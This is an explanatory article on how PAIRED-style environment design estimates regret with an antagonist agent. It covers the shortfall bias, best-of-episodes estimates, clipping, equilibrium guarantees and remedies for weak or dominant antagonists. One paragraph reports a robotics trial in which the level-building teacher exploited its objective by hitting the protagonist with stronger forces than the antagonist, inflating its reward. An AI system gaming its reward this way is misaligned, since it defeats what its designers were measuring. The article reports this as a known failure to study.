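# Estimating regret in PAIRED-style training: antagonist agents and the alternatives

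## What regret is and why it has to be estimated

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a numerical reward, repeating this until the episode ends. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Its return is the sum of the rewards in one episode, usually with a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. Agents trained this way often fail when their surroundings change even slightly, so researchers train them on many variants of a task.

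*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced PAIRED, short for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design, a method for producing training environments automatically. One learned policy builds environments for an agent and is rewarded for the agent's regret, which is the gap between the best return any policy could get in an environment and the return the agent gets. The best return is usually unknown, so PAIRED uses the return of a second agent instead. The usefulness of the environments depends heavily on how good that substitute is.

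### Levels and the teacher that builds them

An environment in PAIRED-style training has free parameters, which are features the developer has left open. In the maze task that Dennis and colleagues used, the world is a grid of 15 by 15 tiles with a wall around the edge, which leaves 169 tiles inside. The free parameters are the agent's starting tile, the goal tile and the positions of the inner walls. Setting every parameter produces a level that an agent can play, in this case one particular maze. Parameters need not describe a layout; in a second task, with a simulated one-legged hopping robot, they are extra forces on the robot's joints at each time step.

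Formally, write θ for a full setting of the parameters and π for a policy. The expected return of that policy on that level is

$$U(\pi,\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} r_t\right],$$

where r_t is the reward at step t, γ the discount factor and T the last step. The maze agent receives no reward until it reaches the goal. If it arrives at step M of at most T, it gets 1 − 0.9 × M/T, so a quick success pays more than a slow one and a failure pays nothing. It never sees the whole maze, only a patch of 5 by 5 tiles and the direction it is facing.

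The teacher is the policy that chooses the level. (The original paper calls it the adversary.) In the maze task, it places the agent, then the goal, then spends 50 steps placing walls. A wall placed on an occupied tile has no effect, so a maze can have fewer than 50 walls. The protagonist is the agent whose ability the training is meant to improve. This kind of training is called unsupervised environment design, and its methods differ mainly in what they reward the teacher for. The choice of reward matters more than it would with a fixed set of levels. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) points out that the current levels determine the experience the agent learns from, and the agent's behaviour determines what information is available for choosing the next levels.

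### Random levels and hostile ones

The simplest teacher draws every parameter at random, which is called domain randomisation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes it as the case where the teacher's reward is constant, so every level earns the same reward regardless of what the agent can do.

Random mazes have many obstacles but little structure. A wall that crosses the 13-tile interior with a single doorway needs twelve particular tiles filled. If 50 of the 169 tiles are walls, placed at random, fewer than one maze in 18,000 has such a wall in any row or column, wherever the doorway is. The agent can usually step around isolated blocks, so it gets little practice at anything else. *PAIRED* (Jaques and Dennis, 2021), a plain-language account of the method, shows an agent trained on random mazes that cannot find the goal in Four Rooms, a simple layout of four connected rooms,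 because it has not learned to walk around walls.

Rare levels also carry little weight in an average. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse in a maze whose cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in a share α of the training levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner, but is otherwise optimal, has an average return at most α below the optimum. Training that stops within α of the optimum can therefore produce this mouse, which fails when the cheese is elsewhere.

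Random generation can still be useful. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, got good results by generating levels at random, keeping those with high estimated regret and training on these repeatedly. The problems are training on random levels indiscriminately and, in larger environments, finding good ones at all. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, give the example of mazes with a locked door and a key. In most random mazes, the agent can ignore the key and treat the door as a wall. The door blocks the way to the goal in only a very small subset of mazes, and those are potentially the hardest levels to learn.

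One could instead reward the teacher with the negative of the agent's return. This produces levels that target the agent's weaknesses, but it also produces mazes with the goal walled in, because an unsolvable maze gives the lowest possible return. In such a maze the agent's return is zero whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn from. In the hopping-robot task, Dennis and colleagues gradually raised the limit on such a teacher's forces from a tenth of the robot's own strength to the full amount over 300 rounds of training. After that, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

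The same paper tested the resulting maze agents on hand-designed mazes they had not met in training, with ten trials for each of five training runs. Agents trained with PAIRED solved the maze called Labyrinth in 40% of trials and the one called Maze in 18%. Agents trained against the hostile teacher solved Labyrinth in 10% of trials and never solved Maze, while agents trained on random levels solved neither. The success rates are modest and the samples are small, but the results fairly clearly favor PAIRED.

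### True regret and minimax regret

A better reward for the teacher has to separate levels that the agent fails because it is weak from levels that it fails because they are impossible. Regret does this by bringing in what was achievable. The true regret of a policy on a level is the optimal policy's expected return there minus the policy's own:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,\theta)=\max_{\pi'}U(\pi',\theta)-U(\pi,\theta).$$

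If the goal is walled in, the best possible return is 0 and so is the agent's, and the regret is 0. A hostile teacher ranks that maze at the top of its list; a teacher rewarded for true regret ranks it at the bottom, together with the mazes that the agent already plays perfectly. (In online learning the word has a neighbouring use, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out: there it compares a learner's successive decisions with the best policy in hindsight. Here it belongs to one policy on one level.)

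Among levels the agent fails, regret is also higher on easy ones than on hard ones, provided that faster solutions get more reward. With a limit of 250 steps, an optimal policy scores 0.928 on a maze it solves in 20 steps and 0.64 on one it solves in 100. An agent that fails both scores zero, so those scores are also its regrets, and the teacher gets more reward from the first maze. Once the agent learns to solve that maze, its regret there drops and the teacher has to move on to something harder. Jaques and Dennis give this as the reason a regret-driven teacher should produce a curriculum, a sequence of levels that starts easy and gets harder. Their argument assumes that the second agent is perfect and that the protagonist scores zero on every level. At the start of training, only the assumption about the protagonist is realistic.

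The agent's side of the bargain is to keep its regret small even on the level where it is largest. A policy that does this as well as possible is a minimax-regret policy:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{MMR}}\in\arg\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\theta}\ \mathrm{Regret}(\pi,\theta).$$

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951 for decisions where nobody can put probabilities on the possible states of the world. Dennis and colleagues use two small payoff tables to show where it differs from the alternatives. In the first, policy A scores 0 on both of two levels, while policy B scores 100 on one and −1 on the other. Choosing by the worst return alone favors A, which gives up 100 points on one level to avoid losing 1 on the other. Minimax regret favors B, because its largest regret is 1 and A's is 100.

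Their second table compares six policies on five levels, where a score of 75 or more counts as a success. Policy A scores 75 on every level. Each of the other five scores 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one, and each fails on a different level. These five average 80 over random levels, against 75 for A. But A's regret never exceeds 25, while each of the others has a regret of 100 on the level it fails, so A is the minimax regret choice among the six.

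The paper generalizes this. Let C be the gap between the worst success and the best failure. Suppose that successes differ by less than C, that failures do too, and that some policy succeeds on every level where success is possible. Then every minimax-regret policy also succeeds on all of those levels. The policy that always succeeds has a regret below C everywhere, while failing a solvable level gives a regret of at least C, so a policy that fails one cannot minimize worst-case regret.

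The result covers a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, but not the maze reward above, where successes earn between 0.1 and nearly 1. That spread of about 0.9 is larger than the 0.1 gap between the slowest success and a failure. An unsolvable level has exactly zero regret only if all failures earn the same reward. If an agent can earn partial credit without finishing, an unsolvable level can still have some regret.

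### Where the best return can come from

The second term of the definition is easy to estimate by letting the agent play the level several times and averaging its returns. The first term requires the optimal policy for that level, and finding it is a separate learning problem that must be repeated for every level the teacher proposes. The same value can't be used for every level because, as Jiang and colleagues note, levels differ in the highest return they allow. In complex environments, even determining whether a level is solvable is often intractable, according to Mead and colleagues.

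In small, fully specified environments, regret can be calculated with a planner. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) found the shortest path from start to goal in each maze, calculated the return for that number of steps, and subtracted the agent's average return. In a one-step game with six levels and two actions, they could read the best reward directly from the reward table. Dynamic programming also works for a known decision process of moderate size. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) gives a recursion that works backwards from the goal, adding the loss from the action taken at each state to the regret expected from the states that follow. All these methods need the environment's rules in a form that a program can search, and a small enough number of states to make the search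 feasible.

Simulated walking robots fall outside that group. Beukman and colleagues had no formula for the optimal return when a level distorted the robot's movements. They instead used the return of a policy trained to convergence without any distortion, reasoning that a policy with access to the level could correct for the distortion. The difficulty grows with several agents in one world. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) left exact regret out of their experiments with four robots because they could not easily measure it.

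Exact regret computed with a planner can still lead to poor training, because the planner uses the whole map while the agent sees only a small window. Suppose two mazes look identical to the agent, but an invisible goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. A correct turn gives a return of 1 and a wrong turn gives −1, so the best return on each maze is 1. The agent can only guess, so its return averages 0 and its regret stays at 1 however long it trains. When Beukman and colleagues mixed such mazes with ordinary ones and selected levels by exact regret, the agent trained almost entirely on the indistinguishable mazes and did poorly on the ordinary ones. This happens only when levels look the same to the agent but have conflicting best actions, and Beukman and colleagues say it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks.

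### Five levels as a running example

The levels below are an invented example. Success earns a reward of 1, failure earns 0, and there is no discounting, so a policy's expected return is its success rate. The antagonist is PAIRED's second agent, whose return PAIRED uses as an estimate of the best possible return.

| Level | Protagonist's success rate | Antagonist's success rate | Optimal policy's success rate | True regret |
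|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| L2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.7 |
| L3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 |
| L4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| L5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A random teacher would spend a fifth of training on L5, where there is nothing to learn. A hostile teacher would choose L4 or L5, with no reason to prefer one over the other. A teacher rewarded for true regret would choose L4 first and L2 next, and would avoid L5.

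Both agents earn nothing on L4 and L5. L4 could be a maze with a long, winding route to the goal that neither agent has found, and L5 could be a maze with the goal walled in. In either case, both agents wander until time runs out. The difference in true regret between the two levels is the largest in the table, and it comes entirely from the optimal return, the column that is normally missing.

Researchers have had trouble with levels like L4 and L5 in practice. In a robot-navigation task, Rutherford and colleagues scored levels by one minus the agent's success rate, which gives both L4 and L5 a score of 1. The score worked well when they admitted only solvable levels, but did poorly without that filter because unsolvable levels dominated training. Mead and colleagues instead give a score of zero to any level that has never been solved, which excludes L4 as well as L5.

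## How far the two-agent estimate is from the true regret

PAIRED estimates regret with the two-agent gap, which is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's on the same level. Because the antagonist's return replaces the optimal policy's, the estimate is on average too low, by an amount that depends only on how far the antagonist falls short of the optimal policy. Estimating the gap from a few episodes adds further errors, some of which raise the estimate.

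### The antagonist shortfall

Write π^P for the protagonist's policy, π^A for the antagonist's and U*(θ) for the best expected return on level θ. The true regret R and the expected gap G are

$$R(\theta)=U^{*}(\theta)-U(\pi^P,\theta),\qquad G(\theta)=U(\pi^A,\theta)-U(\pi^P,\theta).$$

Subtracting one from the other cancels the protagonist's return:

$$R(\theta)-G(\theta)=U^{*}(\theta)-U(\pi^A,\theta)=S(\theta).$$

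The remainder S is the antagonist shortfall. No policy beats the optimal one, so S is never negative and the expected gap never exceeds the true regret. A large expected gap is therefore reliable evidence of large regret, but a small one could mean either that the protagonist is playing well or that both agents are playing badly. Unlike true regret, the gap can also be negative, which happens when the antagonist is the weaker agent. Jiang and colleagues found that PAIRED often settled on simple racetracks that happened to suit the antagonist. The regret on those tracks was probably real, but the teacher could not use the gap to detect larger regret elsewhere.

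Dennis and colleagues introduce the gap by imagining one fixed level, a fixed protagonist and an antagonist trained "to optimality" on that level. The shortfall is then zero, and the gap equals the regret. In their actual algorithm, both agents start from random policies and learn at the same time, and a single antagonist has to play every level the teacher builds, so the shortfall is not guaranteed to be zero.

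The shortfall can be removed in special cases, such as the one-step games of Beukman and colleagues, where the best reward is known. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which is about keeping a system out of unsafe states under many different settings, describes a more general method called FARR. It runs a separate round of reinforcement learning for every level whose regret it needs. This takes a lot of computation, so getting better estimates from a fixed amount of computation means scoring fewer levels. On a very hard level, the new policy may still be far from optimal, especially if an agent can only learn that level after practising on easier ones.

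The identity also requires both agents to play the same level. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about learning systems that exploited their objectives, describes a robotics trial of PAIRED that did not meet this requirement. The teacher could change the forces on the robot during an episode. It applied noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist, apparently because it could tell the two agents apart. The researchers did not fully establish how, but the agents may have drifted into different states that revealed which one was playing. Suppose the antagonist earns 0.9 under gentle forces and the protagonist earns 0 under forces that no policy could withstand. The gap is 0.9, but the protagonist's true regret is 0. This could not happen in the hopping-robot experiment that Dennis and colleagues published, because the teacher observed only the time step and both agents received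 the same forces.

### How the shortfall changes the ranking

The teacher mainly needs to know which levels have more regret than others. For two levels,

$$G(\theta_1)-G(\theta_2)=\big[R(\theta_1)-R(\theta_2)\big]-\big[S(\theta_1)-S(\theta_2)\big].$$

The gap between the two agents' returns puts two levels in the wrong order when the level with more true regret also has a larger antagonist shortfall from the optimal return, and the levels differ more in shortfall than in regret. If the shortfall is the same on every level, the gap is the true regret minus a constant, so the ranking and the teacher's best choice are unchanged.

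The shortfall is unlikely to be constant across levels when the teacher can build impossible ones. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the optimal return on an impossible level is 0, so the shortfall there is also 0. If the shortfall were 0.3 on every solvable level, any solvable level with regret below 0.3 would have a negative gap and rank below the impossible levels, whose gap is 0.

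The shortfall is more likely to grow with difficulty. Suppose levels have a difficulty d between 0 and 1 and the optimal policy always succeeds. The protagonist succeeds with probability 1 − d, and the slightly better antagonist with probability 1 − d². The true regret is d, but the gap between the two agents is d − d², which peaks at d = 0.5 and falls to zero at d = 1. A teacher that maximizes this gap would build levels of medium difficulty rather than the hardest solvable ones, where regret is highest.

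Early in training this shortfall may well help, because agents learn little from levels they always fail. Dennis and colleagues rely on the two agents improving together to keep the levels within reach. But if the antagonist stops improving, the levels stop getting harder. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems* points out that both policies fail at first on hard but feasible settings, so the estimated regret is zero and the antagonist gets no learning signal. The shortfall can therefore persist on the levels where it is largest.

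The five levels from the running example show both kinds of error:

| Level | True regret | Antagonist shortfall | Expected two-agent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| L2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| L3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| L4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| L5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

From highest to lowest, the order by true regret is L4, L2, L3, L1, L5. The gap puts L2 first, L1, L4 and L5 in a tie, and L3 last. Of the ten pairs, it orders four correctly, reverses three and ties three. L3 falls below the impossible level because the antagonist does worse there than the protagonist. The teacher's first choice, L2, is still good, since it has the second-highest true regret in the table. But once the protagonist has caught up on L2, the gap gives the teacher no reason to prefer L4 to L5.

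The harm from the shortfall is also limited by how much the shortfall varies. Suppose the antagonist stays fixed and training finds the protagonist policy with the smallest worst-case gap. That policy's worst-case regret is at most its worst-case gap plus the largest shortfall. A minimax-regret policy's worst-case gap is at most its worst-case regret minus the smallest shortfall. Together, these bounds imply that the trained policy's worst-case regret exceeds the lowest achievable by at most the largest shortfall minus the smallest. In the table, this difference is 1, the whole range of returns, so the bound is uninformative there.

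Underestimating regret can even be useful when levels look identical to the agents. In the two mazes with an invisible goal, a correct turn earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns −1. The exact regret stays at 1 because the protagonist can only guess. An antagonist with the same small window can't see the goal either. If it also guesses, the two agents' average returns are equal on both, so the estimated regret is zero and the teacher has no incentive to keep building these mazes.

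### Taking the best of several episodes

In practice, Dennis and colleagues have both agents play each level several times. They then take the antagonist's best return and subtract the protagonist's average. For k episodes each, with returns written as r, this max-minus-mean estimate is

$$\hat R_k=\max_{i\le k} r^A_i-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r^P_j .$$

They report that this made the teacher's reward less noisy and more accurate for levels that are difficult but solvable.

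If the antagonist succeeds with probability q, at least one of its k episodes succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. On a level that the optimal policy always solves, taking the maximum reduces the effective shortfall from 1 − q to (1 − q)^k. The values below follow by arithmetic from the invented success rates and do not come from an experiment:

| Level | True regret | One episode each | Four episodes each | Ten episodes each |
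|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| L2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| L3 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.04 | 0.17 |
| L4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With four episodes, the estimates for L1 and L2 are almost exactly right, and most of the error on L3 is gone. L3 needs five episodes to rise above the impossible level and seven to overtake L1. The estimate for L4 stays at zero for any number of episodes, because the antagonist never succeeds there.

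The maximum works well here because a single episode can show that a return is achievable. If a level has no random events, an agent can repeat the actions of its best episode and get the same return. The 2026 paper on unsafe states uses the same fact. Its tasks are deterministic, so a single safe run at any point in training establishes the best value for that setting.

Taking the best of several episodes helps with an inconsistent antagonist but very little with one that hardly ever succeeds. At a success rate of 1%, the best of four episodes averages 0.04, and it takes 230 episodes to have a 90% chance of at least one success. Mead and colleagues similarly note that an estimate based on one agent's best return so far needs enough trials for that return to approach the optimum.

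The estimate can be close to the true regret even when the antagonist is no better than the protagonist. If both succeed half the time on a solvable level, the expected gap between them is 0, but the four-episode estimate averages 0.44 and the true regret is 0.5. The estimate is positive because the agents solve the level in some episodes and fail in others.

### Levels where success is luck

Inconsistent results can also come from the level itself. If a level gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 whatever the agent does, every policy has an expected return of 0.1, so the true regret is 0. The best of ten antagonist episodes averages 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. Subtracting the protagonist's average of 0.1 leaves an estimated regret of about 0.55. The estimate is about 0.24 with four episodes and approaches 0.9 as the number of episodes grows, so extra episodes increase the error.

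A teacher that could set the lottery's odds would get an even higher reward. With ten episodes, estimated regret is highest when the chance of winning is about 23%, where it reaches 0.70, the same as L2. The teacher's reward for L2 falls if the protagonist learns to solve it, but the reward for the lottery never falls because the protagonist cannot learn to win.

This is an instance of a general bias. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) considers M unbiased estimates of different means and takes the largest as an estimate of the largest true mean. The result is too high on average, by an amount between zero and

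$$\sqrt{\frac{M-1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu_i)}.$$

The bias is particularly large when the true means are nearly equal. This applies to ten episodes of one antagonist on one level, because they all estimate the same mean. For the lottery with a 0.1 chance of winning, the upper limit on the bias is 0.9, and the actual bias is 0.55.

*Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) warns that overestimates can misallocate resources, because the data collected may be less useful than predicted. Here, they would waste training time. The paper also proves that cross-validation, which chooses the best option on one part of the data and evaluates it on another, never overestimates on average. But cross-validation is not much use for repeated episodes of a single antagonist. A fresh episode has the same expected return as any other, so the estimate would on average equal the ordinary gap,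 and the correction on L3 would be lost too. One could instead repeat the actions of the best episode several times. The return would be the same each time in a maze without random events, but it would average 0.1 in the lottery.

### Clipping, noise and the number of episodes

Dennis and colleagues got their best maze results after replacing negative estimates with zero, which they had thought might reduce noise. Clipping also raises the average, because it removes errors below zero and keeps those above. Suppose two agents each play one episode and succeed with probability p. The gap between their scores is 1 with probability p(1 − p), −1 with the same probability, and 0 otherwise. Its average is 0 before clipping and p(1 − p) afterwards, which is 0.25 when p is one half. If an optimal policy always solves the level, the true regret is 1 − p, so the clipped average is still too low. If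 success depends only on chance, the true regret is 0 and the clipped average is entirely error.

The expression p(1 − p) is also the learnability score that Rutherford and colleagues use, without an antagonist, to find levels that an agent solves only some of the time. When the two agents are equal, the clipped one-episode gap has the same average as that score. This match depends on the number of episodes. At p = 0.5, averaging ten episodes for each agent before clipping reduces the average gap from 0.25 to about 0.09.

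On the five levels, the clipped one-episode gap averages 0.09, 0.56, 0.06, 0 and 0. This correctly ranks L3 above the impossible level, even though the antagonist usually does worse than the protagonist on L3. L4 and L5 are still tied because both agents always score zero on them, so clipping cannot create a difference.

Before clipping, the variance of a gap based on n episodes each is

$$\frac{p_P(1-p_P)+p_A(1-p_A)}{n},$$

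where p_P and p_A are the two success rates. On L2 the expected gap is 0.5, but its standard deviation is 0.61 with one episode each, 0.30 with four and 0.19 with ten. Halving the noise takes four times as many episodes, and that is time the agents could have spent on other levels.

Whether the maximum reduces noise depends on how often the antagonist succeeds. With four episodes on L2, the antagonist succeeds at least once almost every time, so nearly all the remaining noise comes from the protagonist's average. The standard deviation is 0.23, compared with 0.30 for a difference of two averages. On L3, the antagonist often fails all four times, so the maximum varies between 0 and 1 and the standard deviation is 0.47, compared with 0.30 for the difference of averages. Changing the number of episodes also changes the expected maximum, so scores based on four episodes and on ten are not directly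 comparable.

Noise in the gap can affect the two agents as well as the teacher. Dennis and colleagues tried training the agents on regret and on the ordinary task reward, and found that the ordinary reward led to more complex behaviour. They suspected that regret was too noisy because it depends on the other agent's luck, which an agent can't see or control. But the evidence is mixed, because the agents they tested on unfamiliar mazes had trained on regret.

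### The guarantee with coordination

Even when all expected returns are known exactly, it is unclear whether a protagonist trained against a learned antagonist ends up with a minimax-regret policy. Dennis and colleagues prove two results about this, both for a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs.

Their Theorem 2 adds the coordination assumption that the teacher and antagonist together form a best response to the protagonist, so they could not increase the gap even by changing the level and the antagonist's policy at the same time. If the three players are in equilibrium and this assumption holds, the protagonist has a minimax-regret policy.

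The proof treats the teacher and antagonist as a single player. For any protagonist policy, the largest gap this player can achieve is

$$\max_{\theta,\,\pi^A}\big[U(\pi^A,\theta)-U(\pi^P,\theta)\big]=\max_{\theta}\,\mathrm{Regret}(\pi^P,\theta),$$

because it can pair any level with the antagonist policy that is optimal there. The shortfall on that level is then zero. Whatever the combined player gains the protagonist loses, so this is a two-player zero-sum game. By the minimax theorem, each side's equilibrium strategy in such a game is the one that does best against its strongest opponent. For the protagonist, that means minimizing the largest gap, which is also the largest regret.

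The result depends mostly on the coordination assumption, which an equilibrium alone does not guarantee. The same problem arises in games between teams. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) notes that in some Nash equilibria, two teammates could do better by changing strategies together, although neither could by changing alone. According to *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023), a team with enough communication can get the full value of the corresponding two-player game. Without that communication, the team's worst equilibrium can be much worse than its best.

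In some environments, such as the two mazes with an invisible goal, no equilibrium satisfies Theorem 2's assumption. If the teacher builds one maze more often, say the left one, the protagonist learns to turn left and the expected gap is at most zero. The teacher and antagonist could raise it to 2 by switching together to the right maze and a right turn. If the teacher builds both mazes equally often, the antagonist sees only what the protagonist sees and cannot beat it on average, so the expected gap is zero. The teacher and antagonist could then raise it to at least 1 by switching together to one maze and the correct turn. Theorem 2 therefore never applies here unless the antagonist gets extra information about which maze it is in.

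### The guarantee without coordination

Theorem 10, in the paper's appendix, drops the coordination assumption. In any Nash equilibrium of the three players, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level.

The protagonist could always copy the antagonist's policy, which would make the gap zero. Its equilibrium policy must do at least as well, so the equilibrium gap is zero or less. At equilibrium, the teacher also can't increase the gap by switching to another level, so the gap is zero or less on every level.

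Combined with the shortfall identity, this gives

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi^P,\theta)\le S(\theta)\quad\text{for every level }\theta.$$

If the antagonist is optimal on every level, the protagonist has no regret on any level, with or without coordination. If the antagonist is within 0.05 of optimal on every level, so is the protagonist. Dennis and colleagues take the theorem as a reason to look for ways to strengthen the antagonist.

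With a weak antagonist, the bound barely limits the protagonist's true regret. Suppose the protagonist in the running example improves from 0.3 to 0.8 on L2 and nothing else changes. It now matches or beats the antagonist on all five levels, as Theorem 10 requires, but its regret on L4 is still 1.

The game also has an equilibrium in which neither agent learns anything. Suppose the teacher builds only L5, the impossible maze, and both agents stand still in every maze. Neither agent can gain by changing its policy, because no policy can solve L5. The teacher can't gain by building a different maze, because both agents would stand still there too. Theorem 10 holds, with zero return for both agents on every level, yet the protagonist has a regret of 1 on every solvable level. The teacher and antagonist could leave this equilibrium if the teacher built a solvable maze and the antagonist learned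 to solve it, but neither benefits from changing alone.

Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web*, reach the same practical conclusion that without coordination, PAIRED only forces the protagonist to become as good as the antagonist. They add that training several agents by gradient steps is not guaranteed to converge and often doesn't. In that case the agents may never reach an equilibrium of either kind.

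## Recognising and repairing a weak or mismatched antagonist

A small gap can mean that the protagonist has caught up, that the antagonist is stuck, or that both agents are failing every level. To tell these apart, it helps to record each agent's average return on the teacher's levels, the difficulty of those levels (such as the shortest path through a maze), and both agents' returns on a fixed set of levels outside the teacher's control. Training can also go wrong even when the antagonist is good, for example when the teacher's policy collapses onto a few designs.

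### An antagonist that stops improving

Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 1, and each agent solves every level up to a certain difficulty and fails all harder ones. The antagonist is stuck at 0.6 and the protagonist starts at 0.3. The gap is 1 on levels between 0.3 and 0.6 and 0 everywhere else, so the teacher builds levels in that range and the protagonist learns to solve them. Once the protagonist reaches 0.6, the gap is 0 on every level. The true regret is still 1 on every solvable level above 0.6, but the teacher gets the same reward for building those levels as for building the easiest ones.

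The teacher's reward can also keep the antagonist from improving. In this example, the teacher gets the most reward for levels that the antagonist already solves and has little left to learn from. The antagonist would improve faster on levels just above 0.6, but the teacher gets no reward for building those until the antagonist starts to succeed on them.

When the antagonist is weak, the protagonist's return climbs towards the antagonist's in the training curves, the gap falls to zero and the levels stop getting harder. A successful run can look the same, because the gap also vanishes when both agents have become optimal. A flat antagonist return is also weak evidence, because if the levels are getting harder, an agent has to improve just to keep its average return steady.

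A better check is to save copies of the antagonist during training and run them all on the same solvable levels, including some harder than the teacher currently builds. If the later copies do no better than the earlier ones and still fail many levels, the antagonist is stuck. One could then encourage it to explore more, or train it on some random levels as well as the teacher's. Swapping the agents' roles or adding more agents may also help. The case for these remedies rests on how the training works, and how well they work will depend on why the antagonist got stuck.

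### Agents that score alike

The protagonist and antagonist usually have the same network design and learn from the same levels with the same algorithm. Early in training, both perform poorly and the difference between their scores is mostly luck. Suppose the antagonist solves a certain kind of level 12% of the time and the protagonist 10%. The expected gap is 0.02, but if each agent plays four episodes, the measured gap has a standard deviation of 0.22. The teacher would need about 490 levels of this kind before the average gap was two standard errors above zero, and both agents would have changed by then.

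The two return curves nearly overlap, and the gap between them keeps changing sign. Both agents may still be improving, which distinguishes this case from a stuck antagonist. One can check by rerunning both agents on the same levels without further training. If different levels have the largest gaps the second time, the teacher has been learning from noise.

Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, found that the protagonist and antagonist earned nearly equal returns in mazes where the teacher had 25 steps for placing walls. Plain PAIRED's teacher placed fewer walls as training went on, and many of its mazes were almost empty. This is only partial evidence that a weak signal was the cause, because the teacher's policy had also collapsed in these runs, and two agents will naturally score alike in mazes that are easy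 for both.

Max-minus-mean, which subtracts the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best, gives a much clearer signal here. With the same success rates and four episodes each, it averages 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.51, so about 12 levels are enough, rather than 490. Most of that 0.30 reflects the agents' inconsistency rather than the antagonist's small lead. The estimate still helps the teacher find levels that the agents can sometimes solve, provided success isn't a matter of luck.

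Another option is to give the antagonist a head start, for example by updating it more often, but a large lead can cause a different problem.

### An antagonist too far ahead

The clearest example comes from CarRacing, a simulated driving task. The teacher chooses 12 control points on a 10 by 10 grid, one at a time, and a program turns them into a smooth closed track. The driver sees a 96 by 96 pixel image of the car from above and controls the steering, accelerator and brake. It earns a reward for each new piece of track it covers and receives a small penalty at every time step.

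Mediratta and colleagues trained plain PAIRED on this task for 5 million steps. Early on, the teacher found tracks where the protagonist did much worse than the antagonist. The protagonist's average return levelled off and stayed below the antagonist's throughout training. After 2 million steps, the tracks became much less complex, and the teacher kept producing simple round ones. The antagonist drove these well, but the protagonist still couldn't at the end of training, even though both had used the same algorithm on the same tracks.

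The protagonist also did badly on 20 test tracks modelled on Formula One circuits. Its return averaged 26 over ten training runs, compared with 531 for Robust PLR, the replay method from Jiang and colleagues. Its average return was negative on nine of the tracks, meaning the time penalty exceeded the reward it earned by driving.

In this case the antagonist is too far ahead of the protagonist, and making it stronger would not help. The gap on the round tracks is probably close to the true regret, so even a teacher trained on the exact regret might build the same tracks. As long as the protagonist doesn't learn to drive them, the teacher has no incentive to build different ones.

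The warning sign in the training curves is that the antagonist's return stays high and the protagonist's stays low while the levels get simpler. A wide gap alone is normal for a while, because the teacher is trained to produce one. Training a new agent on only the simple levels can confirm the diagnosis. If it learns to solve them, the old protagonist is probably stuck in a bad policy.

### Imitation between the agents

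An antagonist that already solves these levels can serve as a demonstrator. Mediratta and colleagues added an imitation term to the protagonist's loss, the quantity that training tries to minimize:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi^P)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\pi^P)+c\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi^P}\left[\sum_a \pi^A(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi^A(a\mid s)}{\pi^P(a\mid s)}\right].$$

The first term is the ordinary loss of PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the protagonist's action probabilities π^P are from the antagonist's π^A. The constant c sets the strength of imitation. (For continuous controls such as steering, an integral replaces the sum.)

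Suppose an agent can turn left or right, and in some situation the antagonist turns left 90% of the time and the protagonist 10%. The divergence between their policies is 1.76. It falls to 0.37 if the protagonist turns left 50% of the time, and to zero if the two agents match. The protagonist can therefore learn from the antagonist even in episodes where it earns no reward.

The situations s come from the protagonist's own episodes, so the antagonist's choices are relevant to the mistakes the protagonist makes. A possible weakness is that the antagonist has little experience of those situations. A good driver, for example, may rarely have practised getting back onto the track from the grass.

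In one-way imitation, only the protagonist has this extra term. In two-way imitation, the antagonist also has one that pulls it towards the protagonist. Mediratta and colleagues tuned the term's strength, c, and how often to apply it. They applied it every 10 gradient updates with c = 0.5 in CarRacing, every 25 with c = 0.1 in mazes with 25 wall-placing steps, and every 5 with c = 0.01 in a second set of mazes, where the number of steps was drawn at random between 0 and 60.

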